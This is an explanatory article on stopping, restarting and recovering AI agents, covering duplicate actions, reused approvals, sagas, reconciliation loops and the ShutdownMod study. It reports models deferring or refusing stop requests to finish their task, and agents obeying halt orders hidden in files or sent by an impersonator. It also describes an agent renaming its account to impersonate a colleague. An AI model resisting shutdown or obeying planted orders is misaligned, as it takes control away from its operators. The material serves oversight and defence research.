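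Khan also killed LangGraph at different points in a short task with five writes to disk. LangGraph repeated finished work after a kill at any of the four points before the last write. CrewAI also repeated work, but its own records did not show the duplicate. A counter in its saved state ended at the correct value, 11, because CrewAI had restarted from its initial values and counted again. Only a separate record of effects showed that the first step had run twice. A company that compared its ledger only with the framework's state would miss a duplicate payment of this kind, so it also needs to check the bank's list.

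The contract deliberately does not cover the case where the bank pays but its reply gets lost. The framework cannot detect that the payment went through, and Khan leaves that case to idempotency keys. Khan also ran the same kind of task on DBOS, a journal-based system, which passed every test Khan applied. DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to continue after a human answered, which matters little if the human took an hour to reply.

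### One approval, several payments

A restart can also reuse a human approval. Suppose LangGraph pauses the invoice agent until a manager approves a payment, and two processes then resume the run at the same moment. This could happen if the manager's click reaches two servers, or if a supervisor mistakes a slow process for a dead one and starts a replacement. In Khan's tests with two processes, both carried out the approved action in all ten trials, and neither reported an error. With sixteen processes, one approval led to sixteen actions in each of ten trials. Over 400 trials with different numbers of processes and slightly different timing, 400 approvals led to 2,628 actions.

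LangGraph does not durably mark an approval as used until the approved step has finished, so any process that resumes the run before then can use the same approval. When the step took two seconds, processes that started up to a second apart all carried out the action. A step that waits thirty seconds for a bank or a model would leave the approval reusable for about that long. Resuming the run again after the step had finished had no effect, so a developer who let each resume finish before testing the next would not find the fault.

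A different problem arises when someone returns to the same pause and answers "no" after an earlier "yes". LangGraph saves the new answer but acts on the old one. Khan confirmed this in all 80 runs with live agents built on two Claude models. In a trial run, the agent carried out the action a second time based on the first answer.

The framework's interface is part of the problem, because the resume message has no marker to distinguish an accidental repeat from a deliberate new branch. Khan proves that no software can handle both correctly without such a marker. The two messages can be identical, so the software has no way to determine whether it should start a new branch or ignore the message.

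Khan's repair for simultaneous resumes, part of a package called REMIT, has each process claim the approval in a shared database before running the approved step. The database accepts only one claim, and the other processes stop with an error. With this check, one approval led to one action in all ten trials on each of two databases, and also when the competing processes were on different machines. An earlier version made the claim when LangGraph saved the approval. It failed because LangGraph saves the approval at the same time as it runs the approved step, so a process whose claim was rejected got the error only after it had acted.

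The check is off by default because LangGraph uses the same function to load a paused run for inspection and for resumption, so inspecting a run would use up the approval. Operators who turn the check on must mark each inspection as such. Khan has not tested the check when some machines on the network lose contact with each other. REMIT also makes LangGraph follow a changed answer and refuse invalid state, but Khan reports no repair for finished work that runs again after a kill.

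Even a single process can reuse an approval if someone restores the process to an earlier state. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use digital token. The agent deletes the data. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval, when it still held the unused token, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the token was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. An approval should therefore specify the exact action it permits, and the record of its use should be stored where restoring the agent cannot change it.

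### What recovery systems leave to outside services

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that would sit between the agent and its tools to catch repeated actions. It would log every irreversible call, including the tool, the details of the request and the branch of the run it belongs to. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If only the wording or the reference number had changed, ACRFence would return the recorded response without sending the new call. If the recipient was different, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch. It would also warn an agent that was about to reuse an approval that had already been used up.

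ACRFence deals with reworded requests, but it relies on another model to decide whether two requests mean the same thing. That model may be wrong, and an attacker may try to fool it. Wang and colleagues list ACRFence as a prototype, but Zheng and colleagues tested only the attacks and report no working version. If ACRFence crashed after the bank paid but before logging the result, it would, like a journal, have no response to return.

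Mraz and colleagues propose recording much more. Every task would have a "footprint", a list of everything it reads or writes in the agent's context, in the program that coordinates the agents and in outside systems. The coordinating program would also log each model answer and tool response, as a journal does, and keep a list of actions that could compensate for effects it can't roll back. After a failure, it would discard only the work that depended on the failed step. If another agent had read the ledger entry for invoice 1017, for example, the footprints would show which of that agent's decisions to reconsider.

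The plan would require outside services to accept the task's identifier and be able to reverse everything done under it. Each change would either be provisional until the agent confirmed it or come with a way to compensate for it. With a provisional payment, the bank would reserve the €4,000, and the reservation could expire if the agent crashed before confirming. But agents can work for hours, so a reservation that expired too soon would cancel a legitimate payment. Mraz and colleagues have not built the recovery system. They ran experiments on four programming tasks to study conflicts between agents working in parallel.

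*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents a way to analyse failures and reviews recovery systems, but does not propose a recovery system of its own. For each of 95 failed runs, a language model recorded where the error began, how it spread, whether anyone noticed and what they did about it. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have met it again. In 92 of the runs, the agent did not touch any shared or third-party system, so the sample provides almost no evidence about outside effects.

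Wang and colleagues do describe one such effect in a run from another collection. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some software was. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

| | What it records | What it needs from outside services |
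|---|---|---|
| ACRFence | Irreversible tool calls and their responses | Evidence of what happened when the log has no response |
| *Tracking State Footprints* | Everything a task reads and writes, model answers, tool responses and compensating actions | Shared task identifiers, and changes that are provisional or reversible |
| *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | The origin, spread, detection and handling of errors in failed runs | Nothing itself, but the recovery systems it reviews rely on services to handle effects already released |

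Some systems in the review by Wang and colleagues delay actions to avoid having to undo them. Cordon, for example, collects outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. The invoice agent could prepare a whole day's payments this way, and if it crashed before the release, no money would have moved. But the release still sends requests to the bank, and a crash partway through would leave it unclear whether some payments had gone through. Each payment in the outbox therefore needs a saved idempotency key, and the bank has to honour it.

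## Asking an agent to stop and reaching a safe state

A forced stop works at any moment, but some activities are more dangerous halfway through than at either end. Suppose somebody kills an agent that has converted four thousand of the ten thousand records in a company's supplier database to a new format. A program that expects only one format, old or new, will misread some of the records, so the company would have been better off letting the agent finish. Interrupting a physical process can be worse. In a process plant, as Perez notes, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Even stopping an escalator without warning can injure its riders.

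A safe state is one in which a halted activity does no further harm. Crash-only software should always be in a safe state. An agent that acts on outside systems may pass through many unsafe states, so an operator may want to ask it to stop and give it time to reach a safe one.

An agent that is already doing harm can do more during that time. Suppose the invoice agent is paying fraudulent invoices of €4,000, one every ten seconds. If the operator asks it to stop and waits thirty seconds, but it ignores the request, it sends three more payments, worth €12,000. If the operator kills it at once, there is at most one payment that may or may not have gone through. So the operator should kill this agent immediately, but ask the agent converting the database to stop.

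### Request, grace period and kill

The usual compromise is to ask the program to stop, wait for a fixed grace period and then kill it, as Erlang's supervisors do. Temporal's journal software makes the request and the kill separate operations. According to Temporal's *Cancellation and termination*, the developer's code can clean up after a request but not after a kill. Temporal's *Cancellation*, a guide for Python programmers, compares the two with the Unix commands for asking a process to end and for killing it.

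| | Cancellation | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| What the program receives | A request, which it can act on | Nothing |
| Cleanup | Whatever the developer has written | None |
| Effect on a program that can't respond | None until it responds | Ends the run |
| Record in the journal | Yes | Yes |
| Can the same run continue later? | No | No |

Temporal advises developers to cancel a run in most cases and to terminate it only if it is stuck. Temporal never forces a cancelled run to end, so an operator who wants a deadline has to terminate the run when time is up. The operator needs a third operation, pause, to hold a run and resume it later.

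A cancellation can fail without the operator noticing. A long operation, such as a large file transfer, receives the request only when it sends a heartbeat, so an operation that never sends one runs to the end. According to an answer on Temporal's user forum, in *What's the difference between a terminating a workflow or cancelling it?*, the program can also catch the request and ignore it. According to another, in *When a Workflow is cancelled, how is the ongoing execution handled?*, the service replies "OK" as soon as it has accepted the request. The cleanup may take much longer, so the reply doesn't confirm that the work has stopped.

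The cleanup needs protection because a cancellation can cancel it too. One of Temporal's code samples avoids this by running its cleanup under a new cancellation token. The sample then ends normally, so the journal lists the run as completed, not cancelled, and a later count of cancelled runs would miss it.

When a run is terminated, the server closes it but doesn't notify the machines doing the work, so tasks already running there continue, as an answer in *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* explains. If one of those tasks is about to send a payment, the money may still leave the account after the journal has recorded the termination.

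Developers of an AI agent must also decide whether a stop request goes to the model or to the harness, the program that carries out what the model requests. Perez notes that conventional measures can stop this program whatever the model produces. The harness should therefore receive the stop request first and refuse to start new tool calls. It needs the model only for cleanup that takes judgement, such as writing a note on what remains to be done, and can give the model a few harmless tools and a deadline for that work.

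The grace period has to be longer than the longest step that cannot safely be interrupted, or the kill can land in the middle of that step. If such a step takes forty minutes, the operator may have to wait that long, which is too slow to count as stopping the agent. Developers can avoid this by shortening the steps or preparing a way to undo them.

### Undoing finished steps

Databases normally protect a set of related changes by making them a single all-or-nothing transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with transactions so long that this becomes a burden. Such a transaction might run for hours or days, as Garcia-Molina and Salem put it, and it holds on to parts of the database while shorter transactions wait. They proposed dividing it into a sequence of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, which they called a saga. Each short transaction has a compensating transaction,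 C₁ to Cₙ, that amends its effects. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or, if the saga stops after step *j*, the compensating transactions run for the finished steps, starting with the latest:

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Suppose an agent is booking a business trip and has reserved a flight and a hotel when the traveller cancels. The agent, or a program that takes over from it, cancels the hotel and then the flight. This doesn't restore everything exactly as it was. Other people can see and act on the results of each step before the saga ends, so another customer may have found the flight full and taken a train instead. The airline may also keep a fee.

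A programmer who writes a saga knows all its steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses many of its steps as it goes. Each tool would therefore need its own compensating action, which the harness would have to save before using the tool. If an operator kills the agent, another program has to find the saved actions and run them. That program may crash too, so the compensating actions should be idempotent. Some actions can't be undone, so compensating for a sent email, for example, means sending another one.

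Compensation suits a termination better than a pause, because a paused agent will need the work that compensation would undo. If the operator stopped the agent because it was misbehaving, the compensating actions should be ones that the developers wrote. For example, an agent that has been paying fraudulent invoices should not write the refund procedure.

### Abortable plans

AI safety researchers have a more demanding idea, the abortable plan, which people can switch at any time to having very little net effect on the world. The standard example is an AI that paints a car pink by building tiny machines that copy themselves. A shutdown button would turn off the AI, but the machines would keep working. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines so that a single instruction makes all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves. The half-finished plan and the abort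 procedure together would then have almost no net effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on how to build AI that people can correct, included abortability in a list of principles for a limited AI of this kind. He wrote the list in 2022 for a work of fiction, as he explained in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list. Abortability means that the AI should let people switch it off and should also build off-switches into its machines and plans. His example is an enchanted broom ordered to fill a cauldron. Even if its switch stops that broom, it may already have animated others that have no switch.

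Today's agents can leave behind subagents, scheduled tasks and cluster jobs. Under Yudkowsky's principle, an agent would start these only if an operator could stop them, for example by letting a lease expire. The list also recommends dividing work into time-limited stages, each with an end state that can be described briefly, and using a separate copy of the AI for each stage. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the AI from planning far ahead, but the end of each stage would also be a natural place to stop.

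Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a list of features such as "shuts down when asked" would not help much in building such a system. He was more interested in what produces the behaviour. He still ranked an AI that shuts down both itself and its other systems above one that shuts down only itself.

Cleanup carries a risk because the agent keeps acting after being told to stop, and an agent that would rather finish its task can describe the remaining work as cleanup. A deadline limits how long this can go on. The harness can also restrict the agent to cleanup actions it declared before the stop.

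### One conversion, two plans

In the database conversion, much depends on the plan. The company's 10,000 supplier records hold account numbers in an old format, and the agent can convert 250 records a minute. A separate program reads the account numbers to make payments.

In the first plan, the agent overwrites each number with its new version and, at the end, switches the payment program to the new format. This takes forty minutes, and the agent cannot stop safely between the first record and the switch. If a stop request arrives at a random moment and the grace period is thirty seconds, the agent has about one chance in eighty of finishing in time. If it doesn't finish, some payments will fail or go to the wrong place, and the company can recover the old numbers only from a backup. The agent could do the whole conversion as a single transaction, which the database would undo if the agent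 were killed. But that might make payments wait for forty minutes, a delay of the kind that sagas are meant to avoid.

The second plan keeps both versions of each number until the end.

| Step | If the agent stops after this step | How to undo the work so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty column for the new numbers | Payments use the old column | Delete the new column |
| 2. Make the company's programs write every new or changed number to both columns | Payments use the old column | Restore the programs and delete the new column |
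| 3. Fill in the new column, 100 records at a time | Payments use the old column | As in step 2 |
| 4. Check the new column against the old one | Payments use the old column | As in step 2 |
| 5. Switch the payment program to the new column | Payments use the new column, and the old one stays up to date | Switch back, then as in step 2 |
| 6. Delete the old column | The conversion is complete | Restore a backup |

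Each batch in step 3 takes 24 seconds, so the agent can finish the current batch within the grace period. If the operator kills the agent instead, the database undoes the unfinished batch, because each batch is a transaction. A forced stop is therefore safe throughout step 3, and the grace period saves at most 24 seconds of work. The first plan needed the grace period for safety, and the period was probably too short.

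Stopping safely is different from undoing the work. The company can safely stop the agent after step 6 but can no longer go back easily, so the harness might ask a person for approval before that step. The second plan also takes more work and storage, because it has more steps, requires changes to other programs and temporarily stores two copies of each number. Some tasks don't allow such a plan. For example, nobody can divide a chemical reaction into batches of 24 seconds. Before an agent enters a stretch with no safe stopping point, the operator should know how long the stretch lasts.

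### Whether models stop when asked

A well-built harness starts no new work after a stop request, whatever the model outputs, but many harnesses just pass the request to the model as text. *ShutdownMod* describes 63,000 tests of how models respond to such requests. The researchers took 50 tasks or recorded sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). They inserted each of six stop requests at each of ten points in every recording and gave the results to seven models.

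The requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to notices that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, that the task had been cancelled, or that the agent had used 95% of its budget. Each model could stop, defer, refuse or first ask for a signature check. The instructions identified the trusted operator's digital key in advance, and a program outside the model checked the signature. The table shows how often models deferred, refused or tried to keep working.

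| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These figures understate how often a stop failed, because they leave out empty or malformed replies, which neither stopped nor continued the work. On Terminal-Bench 2, such replies made up 20.0% of DeepSeek's responses and 14.4% of Qwen's, so each model stopped less than three-quarters of the time. A harness that waited for a valid reply would still have been waiting after the empty or malformed ones.

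Models most resisted notices of scheduled shutdowns and production incidents on Terminal-Bench 2, the budget warning on SWE-bench, and the plain request on SWE-chat. They resisted the cancelled-task notice least in all three settings, perhaps because it left them nothing to finish.

The timing of the request had no consistent effect either. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen resisted 21.6% of early requests there but 2.9% of late ones, mainly because it treated fewer of the late requests as fake.

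### Why they carried on

A separate model classified the reasons that the agents gave. These are percentages of the responses in which a model deferred, refused or continued.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
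| Agrees to stop, but chooses "defer" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Takes the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

The reasons the models gave may not be the real ones, but they suggest that resistance has several causes. Some models seem to have picked the wrong command. Nearly all the resistance to plain stop requests on SWE-chat came from Qwen, which resisted 18.2% of them. In almost half of the cases where it resisted, Qwen agreed to stop but then chose "defer". Clearer commands might remove much of that resistance.

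In other responses, the model put the task ahead of the order to stop. The budget warning also told Kimi to stop at once, but Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another case, it confirmed that a shutdown notice was genuine but put off stopping because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. An employee could reasonably ask for time to submit finished work, and a grace period exists to allow this, but the operator should decide whether there is time.

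### Signatures and planted orders

A model receives a stop request as text, just as it receives an order that a stranger has hidden in a file. The researchers first ran the tests without signatures, using one insertion point per task and request on the two benchmarks. They report much more resistance in these runs than in the runs with signatures, including 23.0% compared with 0% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because replies that chose none of the commands always counted as resistance in the runs without signatures but not in the others. The share of responses in which the model chose to stop is a fairer measure. The table shows this share for Terminal-Bench 2, and the results of a further test in which the researchers hid an order to halt in 32 files and query results that each model read during its work.

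| Model | Stopped, with signatures | Stopped, without signatures | Hidden orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check a signature. DeepSeek stopped less often, largely because it gave many unusable replies in the signed tests. Excluding DeepSeek, the three models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably without signatures were also the easiest to stop with a fake request. Anyone who can put text in front of such an agent can halt it. This can happen outside a laboratory. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights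 because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Signatures reduce confusion about who is giving the order, but they don't make a model obey. Of the responses that resisted, 60.8% on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Models usually resisted less often when they checked the signature, but they chose whether to check, so the check may not be the cause.

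In these tests, the program that verified the signature left the model to decide whether to stop. A harness can instead verify the signature and stop the run itself. The model then could not refuse a genuine order, and the harness would ignore an order hidden in a file, which would lack a valid signature. The hidden text might still lead the model to give up its task, but the harness could record that as a failure and restart the task.

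### What replayed conversations cannot show

The models in *ShutdownMod* responded to recordings, and the software blocked any commands they issued, so a model that chose to stop had only produced the right word. The tests don't show whether a live agent would have stayed stopped or what state it would have left its work in. They also count every deferral as resistance, so a model that asked for one minute to finish a database transaction would have scored worse than one that stopped halfway through it.

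The tests also don't cover anything an agent might do before a stop request arrives. The researchers point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant. All the goals came from the tasks in the recordings, so the results provide little evidence about a model that had acquired its own goals in training. Every task also involved software, where an unfinished job rarely hurts anyone.

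Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from a test. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as for genuine conversations from another collection. The SWE-chat results may be the most realistic of the three, although these estimates don't show whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

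### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system can be halted in a safe state, but it doesn't define that state. For the invoice agent, a safe state might be one in which every payment has a matching receipt, and for the database conversion, one in which the payment program can read every account number. A regulator could hardly write a detailed definition that covered both, so the company that builds the system will probably have to define its safe states and show that stopping the system leaves it in one of them.

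Perez explains that, under the Act, the provider must build the means of stopping a high-risk system, and the organisation that uses it must suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk. Neither duty specifies who may order a halt or on what evidence.

Other governments have mostly written about the shutdown mechanism. South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown of intelligent information services, but only at an agency's request. A Chinese safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. In one case study, Singapore's technology regulator recommends running kill switches where the agent cannot tamper with them. In the United States, a bill titled the "AI Kill Switch Act" was introduced in July 2026, but no federal law on AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Perez also found no commitment in the leading AI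 companies' safety frameworks to halting a model already in operation.

The international experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 define interruptibility to include reversing an agent's actions. They make whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects there when necessary, which comes close to requiring sagas. Their guidance on managing agents doesn't cover retiring them permanently. They leave to future research how to revoke a retired agent's credentials, end its subagents and background tasks, and preserve the evidence of what it did.

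Perez also had two language models from rival companies independently classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from the public AI Incident Database, under rules he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where somebody could have stopped it but didn't, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority, since somebody had the practical means to intervene but no clear right to. With physical harm and with agents, it was mostly the technical ability to stop the system. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails in general, because a stop that prevents all harm is unlikely to enter a database of harmful incidents.

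People may fail to stop a system even when the switch works and they clearly have the authority to use it. Perez recounts a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though everyone there was allowed to press it. He died ten days later. People who monitor automated systems have a further difficulty, since attention fades during a task that rarely requires action.

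Perez proposes that the law require companies to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where this is possible, such as the model, the credentials and the cloud service. He would give public authorities emergency power over the computing infrastructure and give supervisors access to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop an agent. He would also require preparations for a stop that comes too late or reaches only part of the system.

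Who is allowed to stop an agent can depend on the task. Any clerk could safely be allowed to halt the invoice agent, because a needless halt only delays some payments. A clerk who halted the first version of the database conversion might do more damage than the fault that caused the alarm. The company would have to reserve the stop button for somebody who knew how far the conversion had got, and that person might be asleep. The company could let any clerk stop the second version.

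## Keeping tasks and stop orders outside the agent

If a clerk kills the invoice agent because its payments look wrong, the agent's supervisor may treat this as a crash and restart it within seconds. The clerk could kill the supervisor too, but another program may restart that. To keep the agent stopped, the clerk has to change the record of which agents should be running, and every program that can start an agent has to read that record first.

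### The reconciliation loop

Many systems enforce such a record with a reconciliation loop, in which a program repeatedly compares the desired state with the actual state and acts on any difference. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers on groups of machines, works this way. A user might record that three copies of a web server should be running. The program, called a controller, counts the copies and starts a third if it finds only two, even if an administrator deleted the missing copy by hand. To stop the server for good, the administrator changes the recorded number to zero, and the controller removes the copies.

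For the invoice agent, the record could hold one of three orders: run, pause or end. A simple loop would look like this:

```
repeat every 30 seconds:
    order = the task's order in the store
    agent = the task's agent process, if there is one

    if order is "run" and there is no agent:
        start an agent from the saved state
    if order is "pause" and there is an agent:
        stop it and keep the saved state
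    if order is "end":
        stop the agent, if there is one
        revoke its credentials and cancel its scheduled tasks
```

The table follows the agent through a pause, a crash during the pause, and a resume.

| Time | Event | Order in the store | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent is paying invoices | Run | Nothing, because an agent is running |
| 10:05:10 | The manager pauses the task | Pause | Stops the agent at 10:05:30 |
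| 10:20:00 | The loop's machine crashes | Pause | Nothing, because the loop is down |
| 10:21:00 | The machine restarts | Pause | Finds no agent and leaves it that way |
| 14:00:10 | The manager resumes the task | Run | Starts an agent at 14:00:30 |

The crash does no harm because the order is in the store, not in the loop's memory. A stop message could get lost if the manager sent it while the machine was down, but an order in the store stays there until the loop reads it. Reading it twice has the same effect as reading it once.

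If the manager had killed the agent at 10:05:10 without changing the order, the loop would have found the order "run" and no agent twenty seconds later, and started a new one. When thirty seconds is too long to wait, an operator should change the order first and then kill the agent. If the operator kills the agent first, the loop may start another before the order changes, and that agent could send payments before the next pass stops it.

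### Symphony

*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, a system of this kind that OpenAI published in April 2026. Symphony assigns work to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Engineers at OpenAI had found that most of them could manage only three to five Codex sessions at once before losing track. Symphony keeps an agent running for every open task on a team's issue tracker, the board where the team lists its work. In the post *Building Symphony*, the system's creator calls it "Kubernetes for agents". On some teams, the number of merged code changes rose by 500% in the first three weeks.

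Symphony treats the issue tracker as its source of truth, the record it relies on when copies disagree. By default, the orchestrator, the program that starts and stops the agents, checks the tracker every 30 seconds and handles each agent according to the status of its task.

| Kind of status | Examples | Agent | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Todo, In Progress | Keeps running, or starts if there is none | Stays |
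| Terminal | Done, Closed, Cancelled, Duplicate | Stops | Symphony deletes it |
| Any other | Human Review | Stops | Stays |

Each task has its own workspace, a folder that passes from one agent to the next if the task needs several. Moving a task to Human Review pauses the agent's work and leaves the folder in place. Closing the task ends the work, and Symphony then deletes the folder. Human Review is generally the better way to halt a misbehaving agent, because the folder may contain evidence of what went wrong. A team can write a script that copies the files before a task's folder is deleted, but if the script fails, Symphony logs the failure and deletes the folder anyway.

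In Symphony, a task can continue after its agent exits. If an agent exits normally, Symphony checks the task again about a second later and starts another agent if the status is still active. After a failure, it waits ten seconds before retrying, and it doubles the wait after each further failure, up to five minutes. The retry rules don't limit the number of attempts. Symphony also kills an agent that has sent no updates for five minutes and schedules a retry.

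The orchestrator keeps its list of running agents and pending retries only in memory, so a crash erases it. It can recover without a database because the tracker and the task folders hold the rest of the state it needs. After a restart, it queries the tracker for finished tasks and deletes their folders. It then fetches the active tasks and starts agents in the folders that remain. A new agent gets its predecessor's files but starts a new conversation. If an old agent process survived the crash, the new orchestrator has no record of it and may start a second agent in the same folder.

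Symphony's creator also handles changes of plan through the tracker. When an agent has gone badly wrong, he rewrites the task's description and moves the task to a status called "Rework". The team instructs agents to start tasks with this status from scratch and avoid the old approach.

### Gas Town

Gas Town, which the software engineer Steve Yegge built to coordinate many coding agents, also keeps its tasks outside the agents. Each task is a record called a bead. Yegge told Software Engineering Daily that the first version kept the beads in a text file under Git, a version-control system, and copied them into a database. Changes to the file often conflicted, and the database copy went out of date. According to Gas Town's *Dolt Storage Architecture* (2026), the system now keeps everything in Dolt, a database that versions its contents as Git does.

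Gas Town assigns a task by attaching it to an agent's "hook". Gas Town's *The Propulsion Principle* tells agents to start immediately if they find work there, because a restarted agent that waited for confirmation could hold up everyone who depended on it. This speeds up recovery, but killing an agent doesn't cancel its task, which stays on the hook and is started immediately by the next session. Similarly, Gas Town's *Services Commands* describes an option of the start command that, after a full stop, brings back every worker that still has a task attached.

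An operator can keep a project's agents stopped by "parking" or "docking" the project. According to Gas Town's *Property Layers*, parking is temporary and affects only one installation, while docking adds a lasting label to the project's record that other installations receive when they synchronise. Gas Town parks every project before it copies its databases to GitHub. It has to shut down the database server to make a copy, which can take from about 90 seconds to more than 20 minutes. The agents that monitor the workers would otherwise notice that the server was down and restart it during the copy.

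Parking works only if every command that starts work checks whether the project is parked. Gas Town's release notes, *gastownhall/gastown v0.9.0*, list new checks for parked projects in two commands that assign work, so earlier versions of those commands could presumably send work to a parked project.

Gas Town's developers also found that some facts don't belong in the store. They used to record whether each agent was running, and the record was sometimes wrong. Gas Town's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* explains that the system now checks the agents' terminal sessions instead. Orders still have to be stored, because a program can't observe what an operator wants the way it can observe whether a process exists. It has to observe the right process, though. Gas Town's monitoring program checked that a session existed but not that the agent inside was still running, so a
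 session whose agent had died could block the agent's replacement.

Gas Town nevertheless failed, and Yegge's explanation has little to do with how it stored tasks. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Yegge wrote that he used Gas Town only to build itself, and that it worked brilliantly until Anthropic released Opus 4.7. He said the new model never got round to the real work because it "always wanted to fiddle with Gas Town itself", and he mentioned other problems without listing them. According to an author's note in *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026), he had moved all his work to a successor by May 2026. His account is a recollection, not a controlled comparison of models, but it illustrates that saving a task across restarts does not ensure that an agent will do it.

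### Orders that arrive late

A reconciliation loop acts on the last order it read, which may be out of date. With Symphony's default settings, an agent can continue for about thirty seconds after somebody closes its task. Keeping several copies of the record can make the delay much longer. An offline Gas Town installation won't receive a new docking label until it synchronises, so its agents could run for days after somebody docked the project.

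Copies can also conflict when they are merged. By default, Gas Town keeps the newest version, which would be dangerous for a stop order because a routine update on another machine could overwrite it. For labels, however, the merged record keeps every label from either copy. A docking label should survive, although a label that somebody had removed might also come back. For stop orders, that error is preferable to losing the label, since a project that stays stopped too long usually does less harm than one that restarts by mistake.

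Programs can reduce the delay by rereading the order just before they act. Symphony checks the tracker before it retries a task and again after each agent turn. The invoice agent's harness could read the order from the main store, not a copy, before each payment, which would cut the delay from thirty seconds to a fraction of a second.

### Two agents with one task

If two supervisors see that the invoice task has no agent, each may start one. To prevent this, a supervisor can claim the task by writing its name in the task's record before it starts an agent. Checking that the task is free and writing the name must be a single operation. Otherwise, both supervisors can find the task free before either writes its name. A database can combine the two steps in an instruction such as "make A the owner if there is no owner", which succeeds for only one supervisor. Khan's repair for simultaneous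 resumes relies on the same kind of claim.

In Symphony, a single orchestrator makes all the claims and keeps them in memory, which is simpler and works as long as there is only one. If someone started a second orchestrator for the same board, perhaps because they wrongly thought the first had died, each would keep its own list of claims and start an agent for every open task.

A claim also needs a way to end, or a dead agent would keep its task forever. Gas Town's *Agent Management Commands* includes a command that finds and removes out-of-date assignments. Another common solution is to let claims expire. For example, Gas Town uses a small file to avoid starting one of its monitoring agents twice, and ignores the file after five minutes.

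An agent can still act after its claim on a task expires. Suppose agent A claims the invoice task for ten minutes and its machine then freezes. The claim expires, and agent B takes over. When A's machine recovers, A continues from where it left off. Having A check the time before each action doesn't fully solve the problem, because the machine could freeze between the check and the action.

The usual remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up with every new claim. An agent attaches its number to each request, and the service rejects the request if that number is lower than the highest it has received. In the table, the company's ledger checks the numbers.

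| Event | Highest number the ledger has seen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A claims the task, gets number 7 and writes a receipt | 7 | The ledger accepts it |
| A freezes before its next write, and its claim expires | 7 | No request |
| B claims the task, gets number 8 and registers it with the ledger | 8 | The ledger accepts it |
| A wakes up and sends its write with number 7 | 8 | The ledger rejects it |

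B has to register its number before it reads the ledger. If it read first, A's late write could arrive between B's reading and B's first write, while the highest number was still 7. The ledger would accept the write, and B would continue with an outdated view of which invoices had receipts.

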